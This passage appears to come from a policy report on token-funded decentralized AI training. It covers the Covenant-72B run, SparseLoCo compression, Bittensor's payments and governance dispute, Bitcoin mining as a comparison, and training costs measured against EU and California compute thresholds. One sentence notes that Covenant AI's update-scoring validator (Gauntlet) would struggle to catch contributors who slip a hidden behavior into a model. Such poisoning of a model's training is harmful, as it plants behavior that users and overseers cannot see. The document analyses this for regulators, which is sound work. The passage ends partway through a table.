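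All of this assumes that the project has broken a law. The Ooki and Tornado Cash cases rested on registration and sanctions rules that existed before either project did, but the United States has no limit on training compute to enforce. The 1977 sanctions law requires a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, so it is easier to use against a foreign project than an American one.

Once the project publishes its model's weights, they become more like Tornado Cash's core programs, because nobody can take them back. Willett's reading of "property" could then make it hard to sanction the weights themselves. But he distinguished unchangeable code from copyrights and patents, and a developer might claim such rights in a model. Prosecutors could still pursue the named developers. Storm was convicted five years after he gave up control of the core programs.

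## Covenant-72B, a language model trained by strangers paid in tokens

By March 2026 the startup Covenant AI had finished Covenant-72B, a language model that dozens of contributors trained together over the internet in return for tokens. Nobody approved the contributors in advance, and Covenant AI can only estimate how many there were. The model has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) and appears to be the largest trained this way. It is the best available test of whether strangers paid in tokens can do the work of a data center.

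### Training over the internet

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, a computer reads a batch of text and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's errors on that text. When many computers share the work, each calculates a gradient on its own batch, and they average the gradients before the next step. Inside a data center, fast cables carry the gradients between computers with almost no delay.

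The internet is far too slow for that. A gradient for a 72-billion-parameter model contains 72 billion numbers, or about 288 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, in the standard way would take 5,000 years over connections that upload 60 megabits a second, a typical household speed.

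Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that lets the computers communicate much less often. It works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each participant trains its copy alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of "inner steps".
3. Each participant subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The difference, a "pseudo-gradient", records everything that changed during the round.
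4. The participants exchange their pseudo-gradients, average them and apply the average to the starting copy, which gives them all the same new model.

DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss in quality even with 500 inner steps per round. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used 100.

Covenant-72B used a newer method, SparseLoCo, which also compresses each pseudo-gradient. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the run, reports that the software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds each change to 2 bits and adds the 12 bits needed to identify its position among the 4,096. A block therefore takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times less.

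Throwing away 63 of every 64 changes would ruin the training if they were lost for good. Each participant therefore keeps a running record of what it hasn't sent and adds most of it to its next update:

sent = rounded(64 largest values of (0.95 × leftover + change))

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + change − sent

When a parameter needs many small changes in the same direction, the unsent changes add up until they are large enough to send. Compression shrank each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2, and participants sent one only every 30 inner steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than in standard training.

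Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5 percent of the time training. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, communication took 8.3 minutes per round, and the chips spent 82 percent of the time training.

Lidin and colleagues say that participants' download speeds did not exceed 500 megabits a second, which is hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. In a full round, each participant had to download about 2 gigabytes from each of 19 others, which would take ten minutes at that speed. The connections were probably several times faster, more like a data center's than a home's.

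### The cost of adding participants

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as more participants join, because copies that train apart on different data drift in different directions and the average loses some of what each one learned. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the computation needed to match centralized training grows by a factor of

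1.5^(log₈ N), where N is the number of participants.

| Participants | Computation needed, relative to one data center |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 20 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Epoch AI calls its figure for 10,000 participants naive, since nobody has run an experiment near that size. The penalty may also be smaller with newer methods. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo beat ordinary training on several benchmarks in small experiments where both used the same data.

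If the penalty is real, it helps compute thresholds, because a threshold counts every operation a developer performs, including those wasted by inefficient methods. A network of 10,000 participants that used 10^25 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one a single data center could train with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

SparseLoCo also requires every participant to hold a complete copy of the model, so larger models need participants with more hardware. Covenant AI expected each one to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-center chips more powerful than the H100. A server with eight of them costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the participants were companies and investors with data-center equipment rather than people with only a gaming graphics card.

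Some researchers are trying to lower that barrier by splitting the model across machines. Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model whose layers ran on different machines, and another of 7.5 billion parameters with a network of volunteers. Splitting a model usually requires the machines to exchange data constantly, because the change to an early layer depends on every later one. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) avoids this by giving each part of the model its own training goal, so a worker can train one part alone with a few gigabytes of memory.

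On a small language task run on a single chip, BlockTrain came close to conventional training, with an error score of 1.36 against about 1.32. When three computers trained over the public internet, the error stayed higher, falling from 5.58 to 1.81. In simulations of unreliable networks, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60 percent of the updates arrived in time. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works for a model anywhere near the size of Covenant-72B.

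### How Bittensor pays for the work

Covenant AI's contributors earned their tokens from Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into subnets, separate projects that compete for newly created tokens. In each subnet, an owner sets the task, miners do the work, and validators score it. Covenant AI ran Subnet 3, where the task was to train Covenant-72B.

The software creates 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day, according to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the network's official description of its rules. The daily amount was 7,200 until the network's first "halving" on 15 December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The supply is capped at 21 million TAO, and the next halving will come when the total reaches 15.75 million. The total was 11.2 million in August 2026, so the current rate should last until about the beginning of 2030.

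The network emits 3,600 × 365 = 1,314,000 TAO a year. EconoTimes' *Bittensor (TAO) Near $153 as Price Stays Below Four Moving Averages* puts the price at about $153 in early December 2026, which makes a year's emission worth about $200 million. At the early April 2026 price of $338, the same emission was worth $444 million. At the record price of $757 in April 2024, when the network was creating twice as many tokens, a year's emission would have been worth almost $2 billion. The network's budget in dollars has thus varied tenfold in under three years, though its rate of token creation has changed only once.

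TAO now trades at less than half its April level, although analysts at Grayscale, which sells crypto investment funds, said beforehand that the halving could lift the price. A smaller supply does support a price if demand holds steady. A network that pays its workers in TAO can't confidently plan a two-year hardware purchase.

The $200 million is spread over dozens of subnets. The software sets each subnet's share mainly by the market price of its own token, called alpha, averaged over time. It then reduces the shares of subnets that withhold pay from their miners or have weak demand. In an August 2026 snapshot, a subnet called Targon received 0.0377 TAO every 12 seconds, or 7.5 percent of the total, which would be about $15 million a year at the December price. Alpha traders therefore largely decide which projects get money, and they may know little about the quality of the work.

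Miners don't receive TAO directly. Most of the new TAO goes into a pool, an automatic exchange that holds both TAO and the subnet's own token, alpha. The subnet pays its participants in alpha, by default 18 percent to the owner, 41 percent to miners, and 41 percent to validators and the people who back them with tokens. To get dollars, a miner has to sell alpha for TAO and then sell the TAO, so the dollar value of a Covenant-72B contributor's pay depended on investors' demand for both tokens.

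Validators could cheat by giving high scores to miners they own. Bittensor limits this by cutting any score that is higher than validators with about half the stake (the tokens that validators and their backers have locked up) support. In the network's own example, a validator with 40 percent of the stake gives one miner 60 percent of its points, while the other two give that miner 20 and 10 percent. The software cuts the first validator's score to 20 percent.

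### Scoring the contributors

When anyone can join a training run, a contributor can submit random numbers, copy someone else's update or try to sabotage the model, and still ask for payment. Prime Intellect avoided this by choosing its participants. Covenant AI instead used a program called Gauntlet to score updates as they arrived.

In Gauntlet's main test, the validator measured the model's error on a small batch of text before and after applying a participant's update. The more the error fell, the higher the score. Testing every participant in every round would have taken a lot of computation, so the validator tested a few at a time and kept a running ranking. Checks that needed less computation covered everyone and confirmed, for example, that a participant was online and working from the current version of the model.

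To detect copied updates, Gauntlet assigned each participant a portion of the training data, though portions could overlap. An honest update should improve the model most on the participant's assigned data. If an update improved the model more on randomly chosen text, Gauntlet gave the participant a negative score, because they had probably copied the update from someone else.

Gauntlet also scaled every update relative to the median size, so nobody could take over the model by submitting an enormous change. An attacker whose updates looked honest but also taught the model some hidden behavior would be much harder to catch, because the main test measures only whether the model predicts text better.

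The validator accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates went into the model. When a participant left, a spare participant quickly took its place. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and the true number could be higher because the count relies on registration numbers that can change owners.

### What the run produced

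Covenant-72B was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text (words or parts of words, not crypto tokens). Nearly all of it was web text, with a small amount of higher-quality material on code, mathematics and other subjects at the end. Covenant AI then trained a chat version on another 14.8 billion tokens and released both models' weights under an open license.

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Reading one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as many again. For Covenant-72B this gives

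6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but only 1/21 of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Commission presumes systemic risk and 1/210 of California's 10^26 threshold. The chat training added about 1 percent. The project therefore did not escape the rules for the most capable models, because its compute was far below their thresholds. A Commission guideline treats language models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose AI, so lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, could apply if someone offered Covenant-72B in the EU.

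The paper's settings imply that an average round covered about 200 million tokens, with each participant processing 192 passages of 2,048 tokens per inner step. At that rate, the run would have needed roughly 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruption. Renting the chips of all the active participants, including those whose updates the validator rejected, would have cost about $1.5 million at an assumed $4 an hour for each B200. Bittensor's emission could easily cover that.

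Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed looks too high. It put the throughput at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second in December 2025, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, the entire run would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times in the Covenant-72B paper imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP a second, more than 4,000 times slower than a frontier data center.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary data centers, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2, and with two earlier models trained over the internet by approved participants. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

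| | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 40 |
| Training text (trillions of tokens) | 1.1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a passage's ending) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 63.7 |

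MMLU questions have four options, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored far above both earlier models trained over the internet and about level with the two trained in data centers, even though Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. This is good evidence that training over the internet does not ruin a large model. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because the models learned from different data and Covenant AI had access to better-filtered web text than Meta did in 2023.

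Covenant-72B was also compared with old models. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Import AI, said that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Its chat version solved 64 percent of the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 79 percent for K2's chat version and 52 percent for Llama 2's.

A larger open project has since used conventional funding. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced in September that the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang had donated the computing power for a model called Marin. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters, here 23 billion of 535 billion, for any given token. Training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12)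 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest token-funded run so far. Marin publishes its code and training logs as it goes, but its sponsor and managers are known.

### The parts that stayed central

Contributors could come and go, but the run also relied on a few things that they could not replace.

Participants exchanged all their updates through R2, a storage service run by the American company Cloudflare. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own R2 account and gave the others access, so they did not have to connect to one another directly. Cloudflare could have closed those accounts, and an American court could have ordered it to. But many companies in many countries rent out storage, and the team could probably have moved to another provider within days.

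The validator mattered more because it decided which updates entered the model and who got paid, and the whole group followed its selection. Whoever ran it could have excluded a participant, changed the scoring or stopped the run.

Covenant AI's small team made the other decisions. It chose the training data, prepared it in advance and set the model's size and design. When fewer participants joined than planned, it lengthened the training schedule. When the model stopped improving late in the run, the team reduced the effect of each round's average update by about a third, which helped. The contributors supplied chips and electricity but had no part in these choices. A court looking for a responsible party, as Judge Orrick did with Ooki DAO, would easily identify the team.

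The contributors' chips were Nvidia products subject to American export controls. Nobody checked where the contributors were, so some of the chips could have been in a restricted country without Covenant AI's knowledge. Although the software could admit anyone, contributors still had to be able to buy or rent chips such as the B200.

### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026 Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He wrote that Bittensor had promised that no single entity controlled it, and he called that promise "a lie." Three people hold the keys that approve upgrades to the network's software. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports Dare's claim that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, effectively controls all three votes and changes the software whenever he likes. Dare also made four specific accusations,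 which Steeves answered the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of his alpha in them because they were not running, and any sale changes emissions |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts, because Dare was removing honest criticism, and later restored the power |
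| He shut down the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He was not sure what this meant |
| He timed large, visible token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales were not large, less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has a right to trade |

Both accounts of the emissions could be partly true. A subnet's income depends on trading in its token, so a large holder can reduce that income by selling. Steeves would need no special power to do this, as he said, but his holdings gave him more influence than other users had. The effect on Covenant AI could be the same as that of the alleged suspension, which Unchained describes as wiping out the team's income.

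Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controls the three-person group. This charge matters more because whoever approves upgrades can rewrite any of the network's rules, including those for emission.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. *The Bittensor Schism*, an article on the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, says he sold everything within a few hours of denouncing the network. It raises the question of whether he was a whistleblower or had carried out a $10 million "rug pull", in which a project's insiders sell their tokens and abandon the buyers. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, and other holders bore the loss. Dare said the team would continue its work elsewhere.

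The dispute suggests that a regulator who wanted to influence training on Bittensor would have identifiable people to contact, because the network's founder, the subnet's owner and the keyholders all had some power over it. It also shows that the arrangement is fragile. The network lost its best-known training team in a single evening, and a developer planning a run of several years would have to consider that a co-founder's trades could cut off its funding. Covenant AI had already released the model, however, so the break did not affect anyone who wanted to use it.

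### Teutonic and the plan for a larger run

Steeves quickly replaced the project on Subnet 3 with one of his own, Teutonic. It dropped joint training for a contest that TAO Daily compares to king of the hill. Anyone may take the current best model, the "king", train it further in any way they like, and submit the result. If the challenger predicts text better, it becomes the new king, and its maker collects all the subnet's emission for miners until someone else wins.

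To decide a duel, the software tests both models on the same passages, which it picks using a blockchain number tied to the submission. The challenger must win by a set margin, and its lead must be statistically significant at the 0.001 level. This rule is simpler than Gauntlet and needs no check for lazy or copied updates, because a copy of the king can't beat it.

The largest contest so far ran for 70 days, from 2 June to 10 August 2026. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the published description of the winning model, reports 2,163 duels, of which challengers won 203. More than nine in ten challengers lost, and their makers received nothing for the electricity they used. An organization that trained the model itself would have wasted much less.

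Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion parameters, about one-eighth as many as Covenant-72B, but it averaged 62.3 percent across eleven benchmarks, against 57.6 percent for the larger model. On MMLU it scored 75.3 percent against 67.1. Some of the improvement may come from test questions in the training data, since miners chose their own data and the model's description does not identify the twelve datasets in the evaluation pool or mention any check for overlap with the benchmarks. Even so, a small model overtaking one eight times its size within months fits the general trend toward more capability from less computing power. The description also does not mention any safety training.

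The contest makes compute thresholds hard to apply. Covenant-72B's training compute can be calculated from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Nobody can do the same for Teutonic-I, because each winning entry built on the one before and miners didn't have to report how much training they had done. EU rules count all the training that goes into a model, so the correct figure would include the work of every miner whose entry the final model built on. The total is unlikely to matter for a model this small, but the same method could hide a much larger total.

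Steeves has said he wants to train a model with 1 trillion parameters. If all of them were active at once, the model would cross the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 1.7 trillion tokens, fewer than Llama 2 was trained on. The published next step is a smaller model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a copy of the model's description on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a mixture of experts with 110 billion parameters, of which about 7.3 billion are active for each token. The version it describes had only random parameters and was ready for miners to start training.

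Teutonic-II would have to train on almost 11 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Covenant-72B, to match Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. No decentralized run larger than Covenant-72B appears to have finished by early December 2026. Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models, but it doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

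## Bitcoin mining and how much hardware a token can pay for

Bitcoin is the best available guide to how much hardware a token can pay for, because it has financed far more computing equipment than any other token. Epoch AI valued that equipment at about $30 billion in December 2025. People around the world bought the machines themselves because running them can earn new bitcoin, and nobody raised money in advance to build the network. Bittensor borrowed its payment schedule from Bitcoin, including the cap of 21 million tokens and the periodic halvings. China's attempt to stop mining in 2021 also shows how the owners of such hardware respond when a large country bans their business.

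### How a token pays for machines

About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's ledger. To win it, a miner's machine combines the block's contents with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid, and the miner receives 3.125 new bitcoin plus users' transaction fees. Otherwise, the machine changes the number and tries again. At the network size Epoch AI used for its valuation, miners made about 943 × 10^18 attempts a second, so a valid block took more than 5 × 10^23 attempts on average.

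Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software resets the target to keep blocks ten minutes apart. Extra machines therefore change how miners divide the roughly 164,000 coins issued each year, but not how many are issued. In late October 2026 a bitcoin cost about $80,000, which made a year's new coins worth about $13 billion, about 65 times the value of Bittensor's yearly emission at its December price.

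According to the investor data behind Epoch AI's valuation, one exahash a second (10^18 attempts) of mining capacity cost about $30 million to install in late 2024, including buildings, and drew about 15 megawatts. In a network of 943 exahashes a second, its owner would collect about 174 bitcoin a year, or $13.9 million at $80,000 each. Electricity at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost $6.6 million a year, leaving $7.3 million, enough to recover the $30 million in about four years. The next halving, due in 2028, would cut annual income to about $7 million, barely enough for the electricity, unless the price rose or other miners quit.

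Bitcoin can support this because people already hold about $1.6 trillion of it, so new coins add less than 1 percent a year to the supply. Bittensor's emission adds about 11 percent a year to a much smaller supply. Its contributors can sell what they earn only if existing holders absorb that dilution or new buyers arrive.

### China's ban in 2021

Most Bitcoin mining once took place in China, where electricity was cheap and most of the machines were made. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, uses data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards, to estimate where miners are. By its estimate, China had about three-quarters of the world's mining power in September 2019 and 44 percent in May 2021.

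On 21 May 2021, a committee of China's cabinet announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Over the next few weeks, provincial governments ordered mining farms to close, and power companies disconnected them. Cambridge researchers reported that the network's total computing power fell 38 percent in June. It reached its low in early July, at about half its May peak.

Bitcoin kept working, though blocks came more slowly for a few weeks until the software made the target easier to hit, by a record 28 percent at the start of July. Miners outside China then earned more bitcoin from the same machines, which gave them a reason to expand. Chinese owners shipped their machines abroad or sold them. By the end of August, the United States had 35 percent of the network's computing power, Kazakhstan 18 percent and Russia 11 percent, according to the Cambridge estimates. The network regained its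 pre-ban computing power in December 2021, about seven months after the announcement.

The move brought miners under new governments. Kazakhstan's grid ran short of electricity, and its operator cut off the miners in January 2022. Miners in the United States signed ordinary contracts with power companies, and many were listed on stock exchanges, so American officials can identify them more easily than Chinese officials could identify the farms in Sichuan.

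The Cambridge data showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 22 percent of the world total in September. New sites on that scale could hardly have opened within a month. The researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept working, or restarted quickly, while using foreign proxy services that made them appear to be elsewhere. The drop to zero was therefore partly an error in the data, although the worldwide fall in computing power was real. Hidden mining has continued, and in November 2025 Reuters cited an estimate from the data service Hashrate Index that China still had about 14 percent of the world's mining power, the third-largest share.

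Chinese officials closed the large, visible mining farms, which depended on grid connections and local permission. They could not shut down the smaller operators, and the ban weakened Bitcoin for only half a year.

### Why training is harder to move

Each mining machine works independently. It needs a short description of the next block and sends back a few bytes when it succeeds, so a slow internet connection is enough. An owner can disconnect a thousand machines in Sichuan, ship them to Texas and switch them on a month later without delaying other miners. If half the world's miners shut down, the rest can continue the same task.

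Machines that train a model together must keep exchanging data. The contributors to Covenant-72B had to exchange compressed updates after every 20 minutes of work, even with a method that cut the traffic several thousandfold. Developers that use the standard method across several sites need special cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* designs a training run for a single company using 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated optical fiber carrying 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. A large company could easily afford it, but the cables would need permits in several states and could not be moved if one of those states changed its rules.

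Checking work is also much easier in mining than in training. Anyone can confirm a winning block with a single calculation, however many attempts it took to find, so the software can pay strangers without trusting them. No comparable test exists for a training update. Covenant AI's validator could test only a few contributors' updates per round, and it couldn't confirm how much work had gone into them.

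The chips in a modern Bitcoin mining machine can only compute Bitcoin's hash function, so their owners keep them running wherever electricity is cheap enough, and no government restricts their sale as tightly as it restricts AI chips. An H100, by contrast, can train models, run them for customers or do scientific work, so a token network has to outbid all those users. AI data centers are also much more expensive to build. A mining operator who has to leave a country gives up little more than sheds and electrical transformers. The mining figures above include $0.75 million per megawatt for buildings and power equipment, while Epoch AI cites about $12 million per megawatt for an AI data center, excluding chips.

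Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is more like mining. A model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward what worked. Many machines can easily share the work of generating attempts, because each can work on its own problems, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve an existing open model with 32 billion parameters, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as the training. Checking a math answer can be almost as quick as checking a block, although the organizer still has to make sure that contributors ran the right model. But INTELLECT-2 depended on a starting model trained in the ordinary way and on Prime Intellect to coordinate the run.

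### Miners who switched to AI

Bitcoin's mining machines can't train AI models, but AI developers can use the miners' sites and power contracts. *Can the pivot to AI save crypto miners?* (Tomlin, 2026) lists mining companies that are moving to AI. Core Scientific expects to stop hosting other people's mining machines by the end of 2026. Bitfarms has renamed itself Keel Infrastructure and plans to phase out its mining over 2026 and 2027. Iris Energy leases AI chips to Microsoft, and Riot is entering a long-term lease with a frontier AI developer.

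Investors have had a mixed response to the switch. Shares of four companies that are leaving mining rose 80 percent on average from January 2025 to late October 2026, while bitcoin fell 17 percent. But since late July 2026, bitcoin has done better than any of the companies Tomlin tracks.

Bitcoin miners know the token business better than almost anyone, and they chose long leases in dollars. Advocates of token-funded computing might have expected miners with spare electricity to put money into decentralized AI networks instead. A training network that pays in its own token has to offer enough to make up for the risk that the price will fall, while competing for sites and chips with some of the richest companies in the world.

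### Epoch AI's forecast

When Epoch AI wrote its forecast in December 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4, a leading model that year. The computation used in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

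To judge whether that growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much computing power decentralized projects might gather. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of them. Many chips probably sit idle at times, but nobody knows how many of their owners would join a training network. Two earlier projects that gathered computers from strangers provide a firmer basis for an estimate.

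Folding@home is a project in which volunteers use their own computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak, the network reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU's threshold and similar to GPT-4. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every volunteer stays and the network keeps its peak speed for the whole run. The volunteers also donated their computing during a pandemic, and a token project could not count on the same goodwill.

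Epoch AI also uses the $30 billion invested in Bitcoin equipment as a reference point. That money would pay for an AI data center of about one gigawatt, which could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is several times the compute used to train Grok 4, so a token as successful as Bitcoin could in principle finance a frontier run.

Bitcoin's equipment, however, is worth only a little more than two years of its new coins. If Bittensor's new tokens supported equipment in the same proportion, its contributors would own about $460 million of it, enough for roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If Epoch AI's estimate of the losses from spreading the work over 10,000 participants is right, only about a sixth of that would be useful, equivalent to a run of about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a single data center.

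Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 before reaching limits like these, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. It considered the technical problems solvable but thought these projects were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. The companies with the most chips have little reason to help, since they can build data centers that train more efficiently.

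Growth has since fallen well short of the trend. A 20-fold increase on the largest run of 2025 would have produced a run of about 10^25 FLOP by now. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, is still the largest completed run of its kind and is within the range that Epoch AI gave a year ago. The forecast already looks optimistic about the speed of growth, though one slow year doesn't disprove a five-year trend, especially when a few projects account for most of the data. Steeves's plan for a trillion-parameter model would return growth to the trend if Bittensor carried it out.

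### What 10^26 FLOP would cost

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a natural size to budget for. Suppose that an H100 achieves 35 percent of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second during training:

10^15 × 3,600 seconds × 0.35 ≈ 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^18) ≈ 80 million chip-hours

The price per hour depends on the source. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for an H100 on 28 November. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.95, the run would cost about $236 million, well above the $140 million implied by a price of $2 and 40 percent use.

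That is the cost in a single data center. Scattered training causes losses that raise the cost as more participants join, according to a rough formula from Epoch AI. The table assumes that the run lasts 90 days and that everyone pays $2.95 an hour.

| Participants | Computation needed, relative to one data center | Chip-hours | Cost | H100s per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 million | $236 million | 37,000 |
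| 20 | 1.8 times | 144 million | $425 million | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 times | 304 million | $900 million | 140 |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 480 million | $1.4 billion | 22 |

The table shows a trade-off between cost and site size for organizers who want to avoid attention. With 20 participants, the extra cost stays under $200 million, but each participant needs a data center of several megawatts, with a landlord and a power contract. With 10,000 participants, each site could be as small as a few servers, but the project would cost six times as much and need about 222,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

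The sixfold figure is the least certain number in this budget because it extrapolates from experiments with far fewer participants. The rental price could also change. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips in recent weeks, which would make a run cheaper, but a project that tried to rent 222,000 chips at once would push the price up.

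The 2017 and 2018 token sales raised enough for runs like these. Telegram's $1.7 billion would have paid for one run with 10,000 participants, and Block.one's $4.1 billion for almost three. The $24 billion that all issuers raised in eighteen months would have paid for about seventeen. No AI project's token sale has come close to these sums. Gensyn's 2025 auction could have raised at most $30 million, about 2 percent of the cost of one 10,000-participant run.

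Bittensor's entire emission for a year, worth about $200 million, would nearly pay for the run in a single data center. The run with 10,000 participants would cost $1.4 billion, or seven years of emission. By default, though, only 41 percent of a subnet's payout goes to the miners who do the training, and at that rate the run would take 17 years to fund. Bittensor also couldn't raise the money by selling tokens faster. All the TAO in existence was worth only about $1.8 billion in early December, so the price would collapse long before a sale that large was complete.

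At TAO's record price in 2024, a year's emission would have paid for the largest training run in the table. But contributors would have had to buy or rent chips expecting that price to hold, and it fell. A network that starts a run during a boom could therefore lose its contributors partway through if the price drops.

### What a frontier developer spends

A frontier developer spends far more than the price of one training run. It also pays for many smaller runs to test ideas, large runs that fail, and computers to serve customers. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), citing Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion on compute for training and serving. Compute accounted for between 57 and 70 percent of total spending at the three companies the paper covers.

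Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the company spends $236 million, the rental price of a 10^26 FLOP run, in a little over two days. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026.

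All the new bitcoin that miners earn in a year would pay for about a third of Anthropic's annual compute at the current rate, and a year of Bittensor's emission would pay for two days of it. Token financing can therefore pay for a single large model in good times, but no token has paid for computing on the scale of a frontier developer.

A decentralized project would not need to match all of this. If it published its weights, it could leave the cost of serving users to others. It could also copy published methods instead of paying for its own experiments. Covenant AI did much of this, using published techniques and a modest team. But a project that relies on published methods will usually be behind the companies that invent new ones and keep them secret.

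### Whether 10^26 FLOP is the right target

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to passages quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. That total includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, and many of the models took considerably less. If a frontier model needs only a third of 10^26 FLOP, 10,000 scattered participants could supply that compute for about $470 million.

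Until now, outsiders have known very little about these numbers. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that researchers' estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that nearly every leading model of the past year has no estimate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

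Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" of its models, so the largest could have used more compute. He supposes the strongest used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He also thinks methods developed in 2026 are worth about as much as tripling the compute. If so, a developer that had them could match that model with about 10^26 FLOP. The costs below use the same rate of $2.95 an hour.

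| Training compute | What it corresponds to | One data center | 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
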